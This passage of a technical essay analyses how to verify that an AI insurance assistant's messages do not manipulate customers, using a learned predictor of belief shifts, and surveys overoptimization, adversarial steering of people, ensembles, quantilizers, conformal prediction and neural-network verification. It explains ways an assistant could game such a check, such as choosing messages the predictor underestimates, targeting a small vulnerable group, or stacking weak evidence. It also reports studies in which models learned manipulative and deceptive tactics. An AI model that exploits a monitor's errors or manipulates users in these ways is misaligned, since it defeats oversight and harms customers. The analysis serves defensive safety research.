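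The growth is slow because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. But if f also underestimates one message in 10,000 by 0.60, its typical error (the root mean square) rises only from 0.020 to 0.021, which a test would hardly detect. A search through 1,000 messages has about a 10% chance of including such a message, and a search through a million will include about 100. Correlated errors make a search less likely to find a large error. If f makes nearly the same error on all messages with similar wording, a million messages provide far fewer than a million separate chances to find one.

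The calculation assumes that the optimizer can tell which messages f underestimates. The predictions alone do not reveal this. Suppose true effects average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the limit on predictions is 0.16, and an optimizer that knows only f's outputs picks a message right at the limit. The average true effect of such messages is

0.05 + (0.16 − 0.05) × 0.04² / (0.04² + 0.02²) = 0.138

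High predictions are overestimates on average, so this optimizer's messages tend to be weaker than f predicts. Partial knowledge of f's errors gives a result in between. If the optimizer's guesses about the errors correlate at 0.5 with the real errors, f underestimates the message it picks from 1,000 by an average of 0.032, half the figure in the table.

An assistant that learns from sales has this kind of knowledge, because sales depend on how customers really respond. This knowledge can also come from a second model of people.

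*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) compared nine language models, from simple tables of word frequencies to GPT-2, with the judgments of 100 English speakers, who chose which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter. On randomly chosen sentences, the models' accuracy did not differ significantly. To find errors without needing human judgments, the researchers then searched for sentences on which two models disagreed, and changed words in natural sentences to create more. GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" as more probable than "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the second. When people chose between a natural sentence and an altered version that a model rated at least as probable, every model predicted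 their choices worse than chance.

The search needed no human answers because, when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong. Comparison with even a fairly weak model could reveal a strong model's errors. The nine models are now old, and judging how likely a sentence is differs from changing one's mind about insurance, but the method does not depend on the models' age. If an assistant estimates a message's effect at 0.40 and f estimates it at 0.10, the message is a promising candidate for gaming f, even if the assistant's estimate is right only half the time.

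### Target, filter or hidden check

How easily an AI can game f depends on how the developer uses it.

The risk from errors in f is greatest when f is part of the training target, for example when the assistant's reward is its sales minus a penalty for the effects f predicts. Training then compares millions of messages by their scores and reinforces those that score well, including messages that do so only because f is wrong. This can happen even if the assistant has no information about f.

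When f is a filter that the assistant can query, the assistant writes a draft, learns whether it passes, and tries again if it fails. The number of attempts limits the search. With 20 attempts and full knowledge of how customers respond, the largest underestimate averages 0.037 under the assumptions above. A developer can restrict the number of attempts and have the filter return only a yes or no. But if the developer later trains the assistant on the drafts that passed, the filter becomes a training target.

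If the assistant never sees f's outputs, it has no direct way to learn f's errors. The verifier runs f only after training, on messages the assistant has already learned to write. But a developer who trains 50 versions of the assistant and releases the one with the lowest predicted effects can still select for f's errors. If f's error for a whole version has a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest underestimate among the 50 averages 0.045. Hiding f from the assistant also doesn't prevent ordinary distribution shift, because training for sales can still lead to stronger messages than those in the records.

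### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Reward models are learned predictors of which of two answers a person will prefer, and developers use them as training targets for AI assistants.

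Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model (the proxy) and tracked the score from the large one (the true score).

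They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies in nats how far the optimized system's answers have moved from the original system's. With d as the square root of that divergence, two curves fit the true score R:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In best-of-n selection, the system writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The coefficient α captures the early gain and β the later damage. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the largest search in the study, the true score falls to 1.16, although the proxy's score keeps rising. Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

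Gao and colleagues relate the curves to four versions of Goodhart's law, which also apply to a predictor of effects:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the truth plus noise, so selection partly favours noise. This is the formula that gave 0.138 above. With normal noise it weakens the gains from optimization but never reverses them.
- Extremal: optimization leads to outputs unlike the training data, where the proxy's rules fail. For example, f may have learned that politely worded messages have small effects, and the assistant may write extremely polite messages that apply strong pressure.
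- Causal: the proxy relies on a feature that accompanies the outcome without causing it. Longer answers may be better only because they tend to contain more information, so padding an answer raises its score but not its quality.
- Adversarial: the AI actively manipulates the proxy.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the true score mainly to the extremal version of Goodhart's law. It describes its GPT-3 models as unlikely to be capable of adversarial strategies and warns that the curves might break down for systems that are. Those models are several generations old, so the smooth curves found in 2022 may not hold for current assistants.

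The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that adjust a language model directly on people's preferences. The curve for reinforcement learning also fit the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score.

More recent work asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as picking the best of many independent, normally distributed options using a limited number of comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

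√(min{ln M, K})

Optimizing beyond a K of about ln M brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization. For best-of-n selection, K is close to ln n − 1, so the number of candidates, n, can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, M, but no faster. By this formula, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

They tested the formula on proxies with up to 4 billion parameters, using a model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, and ln M explained 99.0%. The experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but it hardly distinguishes these two forms. It also doesn't show whether human judgments follow the same pattern.

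Optimizing against a reward model helps at first, because the proxy and the truth mostly agree. There may be no such helpful phase when an assistant is rewarded for sales and f only limits how manipulative its messages can be. Once that limit binds, the assistant can gain more sales from stronger persuasion only by sending messages that are more manipulative than f predicts.

Optimizing against a flawed model of people can still work well when the goal is cooperation. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and serve soup together. They trained a model of human players on about 16 recorded games per kitchen layout, then trained an AI partner to play with that model. In most layouts, this partner did better with real people than partners trained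 only with other AI players, even though the model predicted those people poorly. But a planning algorithm that treated the learned model as exact could get stuck and do much worse when the other player behaved differently from the model. This is an early result with small networks, but verifiers face a similar risk if they treat f as exact.

### Using an accurate predictor to steer people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that a learned predictor can reveal real weaknesses. In the first experiment, people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen and learned after each choice whether they had won a small reward. An adversary decided when each square would carry a reward, with the aim of making people prefer one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply assign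 more to one than the other.

The researchers trained a recurrent neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played without this adversary. They then trained the adversary against the network and tested it on 157 new people. These participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated players and 50% for someone with no preference, so about three quarters of the simulated bias carried over to people. The gap may be due to errors in the network or differences between the two groups of participants. Its direction fits the earlier calculation, since an adversary that selects for large predicted effects tends to find overestimates.

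The method also worked on other tasks. In a test of self-control, people press a key for most symbols but must hold back for a few. The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing only the order of the symbols. In an investment game based on trust, one adversary learned to maximize its own earnings and succeeded against real players. Another learned to make the two players' earnings more equal, so the technique can also serve benign goals. Dezfouli and colleagues caution that an adversary may push the learned model into situations where its predictions are poor, and they kept their networks small to reduce this risk.

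Human weaknesses can also be found without a neural network. The task with two squares comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to compare quantitative models with psychological intuition as ways of influencing choices. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry that used no learned predictor, only the idea that people are attracted to regular patterns. People chose the target option 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the neural adversary, and the entry beat all others in the competition, which had 3,521 participants. People who resisted the patterns and split their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, while the others won 24.6.

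The organisers, however, concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that quantitative models were the most successful method, and Technion UK (2025) names a computational model called CATIE as the basis of the most effective schedule. The conflicting accounts may concern different parts of the competition, which had one track for schedules fixed in advance and another for algorithms that respond to each participant's choices. The pattern-based entry was in the second track. In any case, withholding accurate predictors from sellers would not remove the danger, because a large insurer can test messages on its own customers. A good predictor may therefore add more to a verifier's abilities than to the insurer's.

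Where researchers have compared the two kinds of model directly, the more accurate one was more effective when used against people. *Learning to Lie* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant began working against its human team after ten rounds. The assistant did more damage when it planned with a model learned from data than when it planned with a hand-built cognitive model. The difference was statistically significant, but the experiment had only 25 teams.

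Inputs designed to mislead a neural network can also influence people, even if the network was not built to model human judgment. Google DeepMind (2024) slightly altered photographs so that a vision model misclassified them, for example labeling a vase as a cat. People were then asked which of two altered images looked more like a cat. The alterations influenced their choices, even though they typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

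*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by AI, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. One method used a learned model to select the most persuasive of several candidate replies, but the 51% is the largest gain from post-training in general. A 51% increase would raise the insurance message's effect from 0.15 to 0.23, above an ε of 0.20. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. A seller who optimizes for predicted persuasion may therefore unintentionally make the assistant less truthful.

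Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to them, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

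This kind of targeting is hard to detect from average effects. If an assistant shifts the beliefs of 2% of customers by 0.60 and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.012, far below any plausible ε. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25, an experiment would need about 6,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that average effect. A predictor can reveal the problem only if its input includes whatever the assistant uses to recognize vulnerable people. Because the users in this study were simulated, it shows what tactics training can find against a model of people, but not how well they would work on real people.

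### Ensembles, pessimism and fresh human data

A common defence is to train several predictors and average their outputs. If five predictors have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, their average has a standard deviation of 0.009, and the largest underestimate among a million messages falls from 0.097 to 0.043. But predictors trained on the same records share many errors. If the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8, the largest underestimate falls only to 0.089.

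Pessimistic estimates use the disagreement among predictors as well as their average. When the aim is to limit manipulation, a pessimistic estimate allows for a larger effect than predicted, for instance by adding three standard deviations to the average. Suppose the limit ε is 0.20 and five predictors output 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.14 for a message. The average is 0.11 and the pessimistic estimate is 0.18, so the message passes. If they output 0.02, 0.06, 0.11, 0.16 and 0.20, the average is the same, but the pessimistic estimate is 0.33 and the message fails. This method also stops the assistant from sending harmless messages of an unfamiliar kind.

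Aouad and colleagues note that both defences can reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom they cite, write in their title that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof that pessimistic training can succeed where ordinary training fails, provided the data cover the relevant cases, but optimization tends to violate that condition. Once training penalizes disagreement among the predictors, it favours messages on which they all agree and are all wrong.

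New human data can correct shared errors. The developer lets an optimizer search for messages that exploit f, measures their real effects on people, adds the results to the training data and repeats. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest a similar cycle for designing experiments and conjecture that it will often converge. Golan and colleagues' method helps to choose the messages, because when two predictors disagree about a message, at least one of them must be wrong.

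Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reward models. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, the final true score rises by

β × d × ln k

With β = 0.2 and d = 3, four rounds add 0.83 and eight rounds add 1.25, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. More rounds do not remove regressional errors, because new reward models trained in the same way have their own noise.

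For effects on beliefs, each correction requires many readers. If the standard deviation is 0.25, detecting an underestimate of 0.05 with 80% probability takes about 200 readers per message, even if a very large control group already exists. Testing 1,000 messages takes about 200,000 readings. The ethical limits that keep the most harmful messages out of the original records also apply to these tests. The completed dataset would be a collection of messages known to manipulate people, so a leak would make the second danger worse.

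### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the optimization instead of improving the predictor. The developer starts with a base distribution of messages that is known to be fairly safe, such as those a trained human adviser would write. The system ranks these messages by some score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by base probability.

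No message can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

Suppose one base message in 10,000 breaks the limit on manipulation. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer breaks it at most once in 100 messages, and with q = 0.1, at most once in 1,000. The bound holds however wrong the score is, even if every message that breaks the limit gets a top score.

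A limit on KL divergence is a much weaker safeguard than quantilization. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence from the base distribution of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Suppose a system sends a kind of manipulative message that the base distribution produces once in 10,000 messages, but sends it half the time and otherwise behaves like the base distribution. Its divergence is only 3.9 nats, so it would satisfy a KL limit of 4.6 nats while manipulating half of its customers.

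The quantilizer still gets much of the benefit of optimization. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1% of samples average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million samples averages 4.9.

The bound requires a reliable estimate of how often messages from the base distribution break the limit. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one message in 10,000 does, researchers would have to test about 30,000 random messages and find no violation. At 200 readings per message, that is 6 million readings. The bound also concerns an average, while the specification covers every message. In a conversation of 20 messages, each with up to a 1% chance of breaking the limit, the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 20%. The base distribution also has to be safe in every context the conversation reaches, so advisers' letters to new customers would not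 be an adequate base for the twentieth message.

### Whether a Bayesian observer is harder to game

A Bayesian observer model is probably easier to game at first, because its gaps are already documented in the literature. For example, people overreact to weak evidence, which the model doesn't capture. Suppose an assistant sends the customer who starts at 0.30 four separate pieces of weak evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.22. The Bayesian observer ends at 0.49, a shift of 0.19, so the sequence passes with ε at 0.20. If people respond to each message according to Augenblick and colleagues' fitted curve, they end at 0.55, a shift of 0.25. An optimizer can find this gap without querying the verifier's model.

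Repetition may be another gap. Sending the same message again adds no evidence, so the Bayesian observer's belief doesn't change. If repetition persuades people even slightly, an assistant can repeat itself indefinitely without failing the check.

But these gaps are easy to state, and the verifier can act on them. Replacing Bayes' rule with the fitted curve raises the predicted shift from 0.19 to 0.25, and the sequence fails. The Bayesian observer's errors also follow a pattern, so once the verifier has corrected its response to weak evidence, the same error will not recur in new messages of that kind, however many are tried. Correcting a network on one message gives no such assurance, because nobody knows which other messages share the error.

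The Bayesian observer's inaccuracy is an advantage when the concern is exploitation, because a less accurate model of people is less useful for steering them. Dezfouli and colleagues tested a related case with Q-learning, a hand-built theory in which people learn the value of each option from its rewards. They trained one adversary against this theory and another against a network trained on human choices. When both were tested on that network, the first achieved a bias of 58.1% and the second 76.4%. The Q-learning theory was therefore a much poorer guide to steering human-like choices, but it is not a Bayesian observer, and the comparison used simulated people.

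Gaps in a Bayesian observer model are easier to find and correct only while the whole model stays simple. The model needs a likelihood ratio for every message, and for ordinary language the practical way to get one is to ask a language model. An optimizer could then look for messages whose ratio the language model underestimates, which is the same problem as gaming the learned predictor f. The developer can avoid part of this problem by measuring how the assistant itself uses each message, but someone still has to judge how strongly the stated facts support the claim.

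## What can be proved about a learned predictor, and what that says about people

To prove with a predictor f that an assistant's messages never shift a customer's belief by more than ε, a verifier needs two bounds. The output bound limits the effect that f predicts, for every permitted message in every context. The human-error bound limits how far the effect on real people can be from f's prediction. Together they limit the effect on people:

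|effect on people| ≤ |effect predicted by f| + |effect on people − effect predicted by f|

If the output bound is 0.06 and the human-error bound is 0.03, no message shifts people's judgments by more than 0.09, which satisfies an ε of 0.10. The human-error bound limits the error in f's estimate of a message's effect. A bound of 0.03 holds, for example, if f's predictions are never off by more than 0.015, with or without the message.

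A verifier can derive the 0.06 from the network's weights, but the 0.03 has to come from observations of people. Suppose an insurer uses the same f in two towns. In one, the effects on people are always within 0.03 of f's predictions, and in the other they are up to 0.30 away. Any calculation from the weights alone gives the same answer for both towns, because the weights are identical.

### Bounding the output of a network

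A neural-network verifier is a program that proves statements about every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. A toy network with two neurons shows how. Let x, between −1 and 1, measure how forcefully a message is worded, and let the predicted shift in belief be

shift = 0.10a − 0.10b, where a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5)

The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU, and many networks consist mostly of ReLUs and weighted sums. The largest shift here is 0.05, which occurs whenever x is at least 0.5. The verifier doesn't know this and has to prove that the shift never exceeds 0.06. It can try three techniques:

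- Interval arithmetic finds a range for each neuron separately. Since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, the shift is at most 0.10. This is too loose because a is never 1 while b is 0.
- Linear relaxation encloses each neuron between straight lines. Over the whole range, a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≥ (x − 0.5)/2. When the verifier subtracts the second line from the first, x cancels and the bound on the shift is 0.075.
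- Branch and bound splits the range and treats each piece separately. If x is at most 0, both neurons are 0 and so is the shift. If x is at least 0, then a = x and b ≥ x − 0.5, so the shift is at most 0.05. This proves the limit of 0.06.

The first two results are false alarms. As Liu, Zhang and Zhao explain in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), a property that holds for the enlarged set of outputs also holds for the real ones, but a violation in the enlarged set may come from an output the network can't produce. Splitting removes false alarms, but each uncertain neuron can double the number of pieces, so 30 of them can produce a billion.

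The latest results of the field's annual contest appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The table shows some of its results. A case counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the winner |
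|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Classifier for small photos | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

The winner had less trouble with VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, than with transformers a thousandth of its size. This is partly because each VGGNet16 case had a time limit of about 20 minutes, while each transformer case had 100 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer benchmark, had also left out cases that a simpler method could easily verify. But the transformers are also harder to bound, and Centaur is the same type of network.

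Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That result needs caution because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the contest, and the transformer benchmark contains hardly any cases with known counterexamples, so it would rarely reveal when a tool wrongly declares a network safe. Even the winner had one incorrect result. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that others can check.

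### Why transformers are harder than their size suggests

A transformer's attention layers multiply numbers computed from one token (the query) by numbers computed from other tokens (the keys). If the message can change both, the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain quantities. Let q and k each lie between 0 and 1. A standard linear bound is qk ≤ q, which is 1 when q is 1 and k is 0, although the product is then 0. The mirror-image bound, qk ≤ k, is exact at that point and bad at the opposite one. Taking the smaller of the two is better everywhere, but the result is no longer linear. Liu and colleagues rewrite it as

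min(q, k) = q − max(0, q − k)

which contains a ReLU that existing tools know how to relax. On 1,400 tasks with ten small models for classifying the sentiment of a text, this gave tighter bounds in most cases and took longer. They still describe the verification of transformers as being at a very early stage.

Some limits would remain even with better engineering. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard with only two tokens if the query and keys can vary freely within boxes, so no known algorithm solves every such problem quickly. But if the tokens can only take values from a given list, the exact worst case for one head is quick to compute. For GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, Ataei obtained bounds on every head that were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those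 from linear relaxation.

A bound on one attention head does not give a bound on the model's answer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) say that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model and propose checking it block by block. The verifier assumes a region of inputs for each block and proves that the previous block's outputs fall inside it. At one layer of GPT-2, the regions they could handle were about five times too small to link one block's proof to the next.

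Centaur has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2, so these methods cannot bound its output. CORE, the small predictor built on principles of memory, has only 452,608 parameters, 300 times fewer than VGGNet16. The main obstacle to bounding CORE's output is its memory updates, each of which multiplies a learning rate, a prediction error and a key that all depend on the input. A message of 100 words has roughly 400 speech sounds, so six layers make about 2,400 such updates.

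CORE's forgetting may help the verifier, because slack that enters the memory early fades along with the stored associations. Binz and Schulz report that the median time for an association to fall to 37% of its strength is 8 steps in the first layer and 43 in the fourth. But they trained CORE to predict only button presses, so a bound on its output would limit the share of customers who press the "yes" key, not the probability they would state.

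Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. The contest includes image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. Two of them have the same design but were trained for changes of different sizes. The one trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, while the one trained for up to 8/255 classified 57% correctly. For a predictor of people, such training would improve the output bound but worsen the human-error bound.

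### Defining "all permitted messages"

Image verifiers work with simple regions, such as all pictures in which each pixel differs from a given picture by at most 1/255. Language has no equally natural region. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text in the worst case. A practical proof needs a set of texts whose structure the verifier can exploit.

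The simplest such set is a list. If the assistant may send only messages from an approved list of 10,000, the verifier can run f on each one and needs no relaxation. A template is more flexible. Ten positions with five synonyms each give 9.8 million versions of a sentence, which is still few enough to enumerate for a small predictor. Neither method covers the context, though, because it includes whatever the customer has written, which follows no template.

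A third option replaces texts with a region in the space of numbers a network uses to represent them. For the sentence classifiers in the contest, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted each to 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The winner found violations in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Each violation is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. A rewording that nobody generated may also lie outside the box, and then the proof doesn't cover it.

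Ladner and Althoff build their regions from synonyms for each word, which covers every combination of synonyms without listing them. They found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. A verifier therefore can't assume that f gives the same output for messages with the same meaning.

Proofs about rewordings also cover less than a limit on manipulation would have to. They can show that every paraphrase of "customers with similar bills usually save money" has a small predicted effect. But the assistant might instead tell a frightening story about a customer who had no insurance, and the proofs would not cover that story because it does not paraphrase anything on the list.

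Randomized smoothing avoids some of these difficulties. It runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and averages the outputs. *CluCERT* (2025) recommends it for large language models because it needs no access to their weights, but its guarantees hold only with high probability. In a simple version, each copy keeps each word with probability 0.2 and blanks out the rest. Changing one word then affects only a fifth of the copies, so it can change the average output by at most 0.2, however large the network is. But a predictor that receives only a fifth of the words will predict people badly, so smoothing, too, improves the output bound but worsens the human-error bound.

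### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next error. It works with any predictor and does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution.

Suppose researchers draw 999 messages at random from those the assistant sends and measure each message's effect in an experiment. For every message they record the residual, which is the distance between the measured effect and f's prediction. To allow an error rate of 5%, they sort the residuals and take number

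(999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950

If the 950th smallest residual is 0.08, the measured effect of a new message from the same source will be within 0.08 of f's prediction with probability at least 95%. Adding an output bound of 0.06 gives a total of 0.14.

If the new message comes from the same source as the other 999, its residual is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the 950 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 0.08. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally probable.

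This limit is weaker than the specification requires. It allows one message in 20 to exceed 0.08 by any amount, so a conversation of 20 messages can be expected to contain one exception. These exceptions may fall mostly on one group, such as customers over 80, unless researchers calibrate separately for that group. Lowering the error rate to one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 tested messages, or about two million readings at 200 readers per message. The limit also applies to measured effects, which contain sampling noise.

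Researchers also can't save money by using one customer per message, because experiments measure only average effects. They would have to use the errors in predicted beliefs instead, and people differ so much that the 950th error might be 0.50.

An optimizer breaks exchangeability when it selects a message for its error, even if every candidate was exchangeable with the calibration messages. Suppose it has 1,000 new candidates from the same source, about 50 of which have residuals above the 0.08 limit. If it can recognize those 50 and picks one, the chance that the limit holds for that message is 0, not 95%.

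Statisticians have extended the method to several kinds of distribution shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight the residuals to handle a change in how often each kind of input occurs. If messages about cancer make up 1% of the calibration set and 50% of what the assistant now sends, each cancer message's residual gets a weight of 50, and every other residual gets about 0.5. The ten or so cancer messages then carry half the total weight, and the 999 cases are equivalent to only about 40 equally weighted ones. This weighting requires that people still respond to each message as they did before.

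Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) developed a version for optimized inputs in *Conformal prediction under feedback covariate shift for biomolecular design*. In their setting, an algorithm uses a predictor to choose promising proteins, and the weights account for that choice. Researchers must be able to calculate how likely the algorithm was to choose each candidate. If it chooses a protein that the original source almost never produces, the interval becomes too wide to be useful. The same problem would arise if an assistant used a new sales tactic.

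*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) drops the assumption that the data source is stable. The method widens the next interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each hit. Over a long run, the miss rate approaches the 5% target, even if an adversary chooses the sequence. With a typical step size of 0.01, it is within one percentage point of the target after about 10,000 observations. However, the method widens its intervals only after a miss, and here a miss means that people have already received a message that moved them more than predicted.

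### Sets of human models

A verifier can prove the limit for every model in a set, rather than rely on one model of people. The age-judgment experiment by Kovach and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's verdict on a photo, provides a test. The set consists of Bayes' rule and the three models the researchers fitted.

For people who were almost sure of the opposite, Bayes' rule predicts a shift of 0.04 and inertial updating predicts 0.27. With ε at 0.20, a verifier that uses the whole set blocks the verdict because the second prediction exceeds ε. This is correct, since these people shifted by 0.29. The verifier also blocks the verdict for undecided people, because Bayes' rule predicts a shift of 0.24. They shifted by only 0.08, so blocking the verdict is overly cautious in their case.

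All four models underestimate the shift for the first group, where the largest prediction is 0.27. If ε were 0.28, all four would satisfy the specification but people would not. Using a set of models protects against uncertainty about which one is right, but the verifier still needs a bound on how far the predictions can be from human judgments, in case none of the models is right.

A verifier can also attach probabilities to the models. The relevant output is then the probability that a message's effect exceeds ε, rather than the average predicted effect. Suppose ε is 0.20, models with a total probability of 0.9 predict an effect of 0.05 for some message, and the rest predict 0.40. The average prediction is 0.085, which is below ε, but there is a 10% chance that the effect exceeds ε.

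### Planners that grow cautious

Robotics researchers face the same problem when a robot moves among people whose paths it has to predict. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treated the reliability of the human model as something to estimate while the robot is running. Their model assumes that a person chooses action u with probability

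P(u) ∝ exp(β Q(u))

where Q(u) is how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. A large β gives sharp predictions, and a β near 0 makes all actions about equally likely. The robot updates its estimate of β by Bayes' rule as it watches the person.

In a simple example, the model is either reliable, and the person walks straight on with a probability of 0.9, or unreliable, and the person is as likely to turn as to walk on. The robot starts with a probability of 0.90 that the model is reliable. This falls to 0.64 after one unexpected turn and to 0.26 after a second. After both turns, the predicted probability that the person walks straight on has dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, so the robot leaves more room on both sides. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small drone flying around a person.

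Later work combines this idea with conformal methods. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) adjust the margin around predicted paths according to recent errors.

An insurance assistant could fall back on a standard summary of the plan's terms when customers' replies depart from f's predictions, much as a robot slows down when a pedestrian moves unexpectedly. But the assistant's errors would be harder to detect, because it observes only what customers type, whereas a robot observes a pedestrian's turn within a fraction of a second. A customer whose belief has moved much too far may still write "OK, thanks", as f predicted. The assistant would therefore need to occasionally ask customers directly what they believe, and compare their answers with those of customers who had not received the message.

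### Guaranteed safe AI

In the general framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the insurance case, f is part of the world model, the limit ε is the specification, and the program that proves the output bound is the verifier. The framework also allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, in place of a single one.

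The verifier cannot establish the human-error bound, because the bound is a claim about the quality of the world model. The bound can instead be built into the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that world models overestimate the possible effects where feasible, and a developer can do this by replacing each predicted effect with a band, such as the prediction plus or minus 0.03. The verifier then proves the limit of 0.09 directly, but justifying the band's width still requires data about people.

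The framework allows guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. A sound upper limit on the probability of a violation is weaker, and an asymptotic guarantee, which holds only as data or computation grow without limit, is weaker still. With a learned model of people, a developer might prove the output bound for a small network, but conformal prediction gives the human-error bound only with a stated probability. The combined guarantee is therefore also probabilistic, and it no longer holds when the messages stop resembling the calibration set.

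Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model. A defender can reply that engineers certify aircraft with imperfect models whose errors they have measured. This reply is good for metal, which behaves the same way after certification, but less convincing for people. Ho and Griffiths warn engineers that people change their behaviour in response to the system they are dealing with, so an error measured before launch can grow afterwards.

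Proof tools have become easier to build. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 contest, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Better tools make output bounds easier to obtain, but testing 999 messages on real people takes as much work as before.

### The same bounds for a Bayesian observer

For a Bayesian observer, a line of algebra replaces the neural-network verifier. A message with likelihood ratio L can shift the observer's output by at most (√L − 1)/(√L + 1), which equals 0.06 when L is 1.27. If every permitted message that supports the claim has a likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.27, then none of them can shift the output by more than 0.06, whatever the prior or context.

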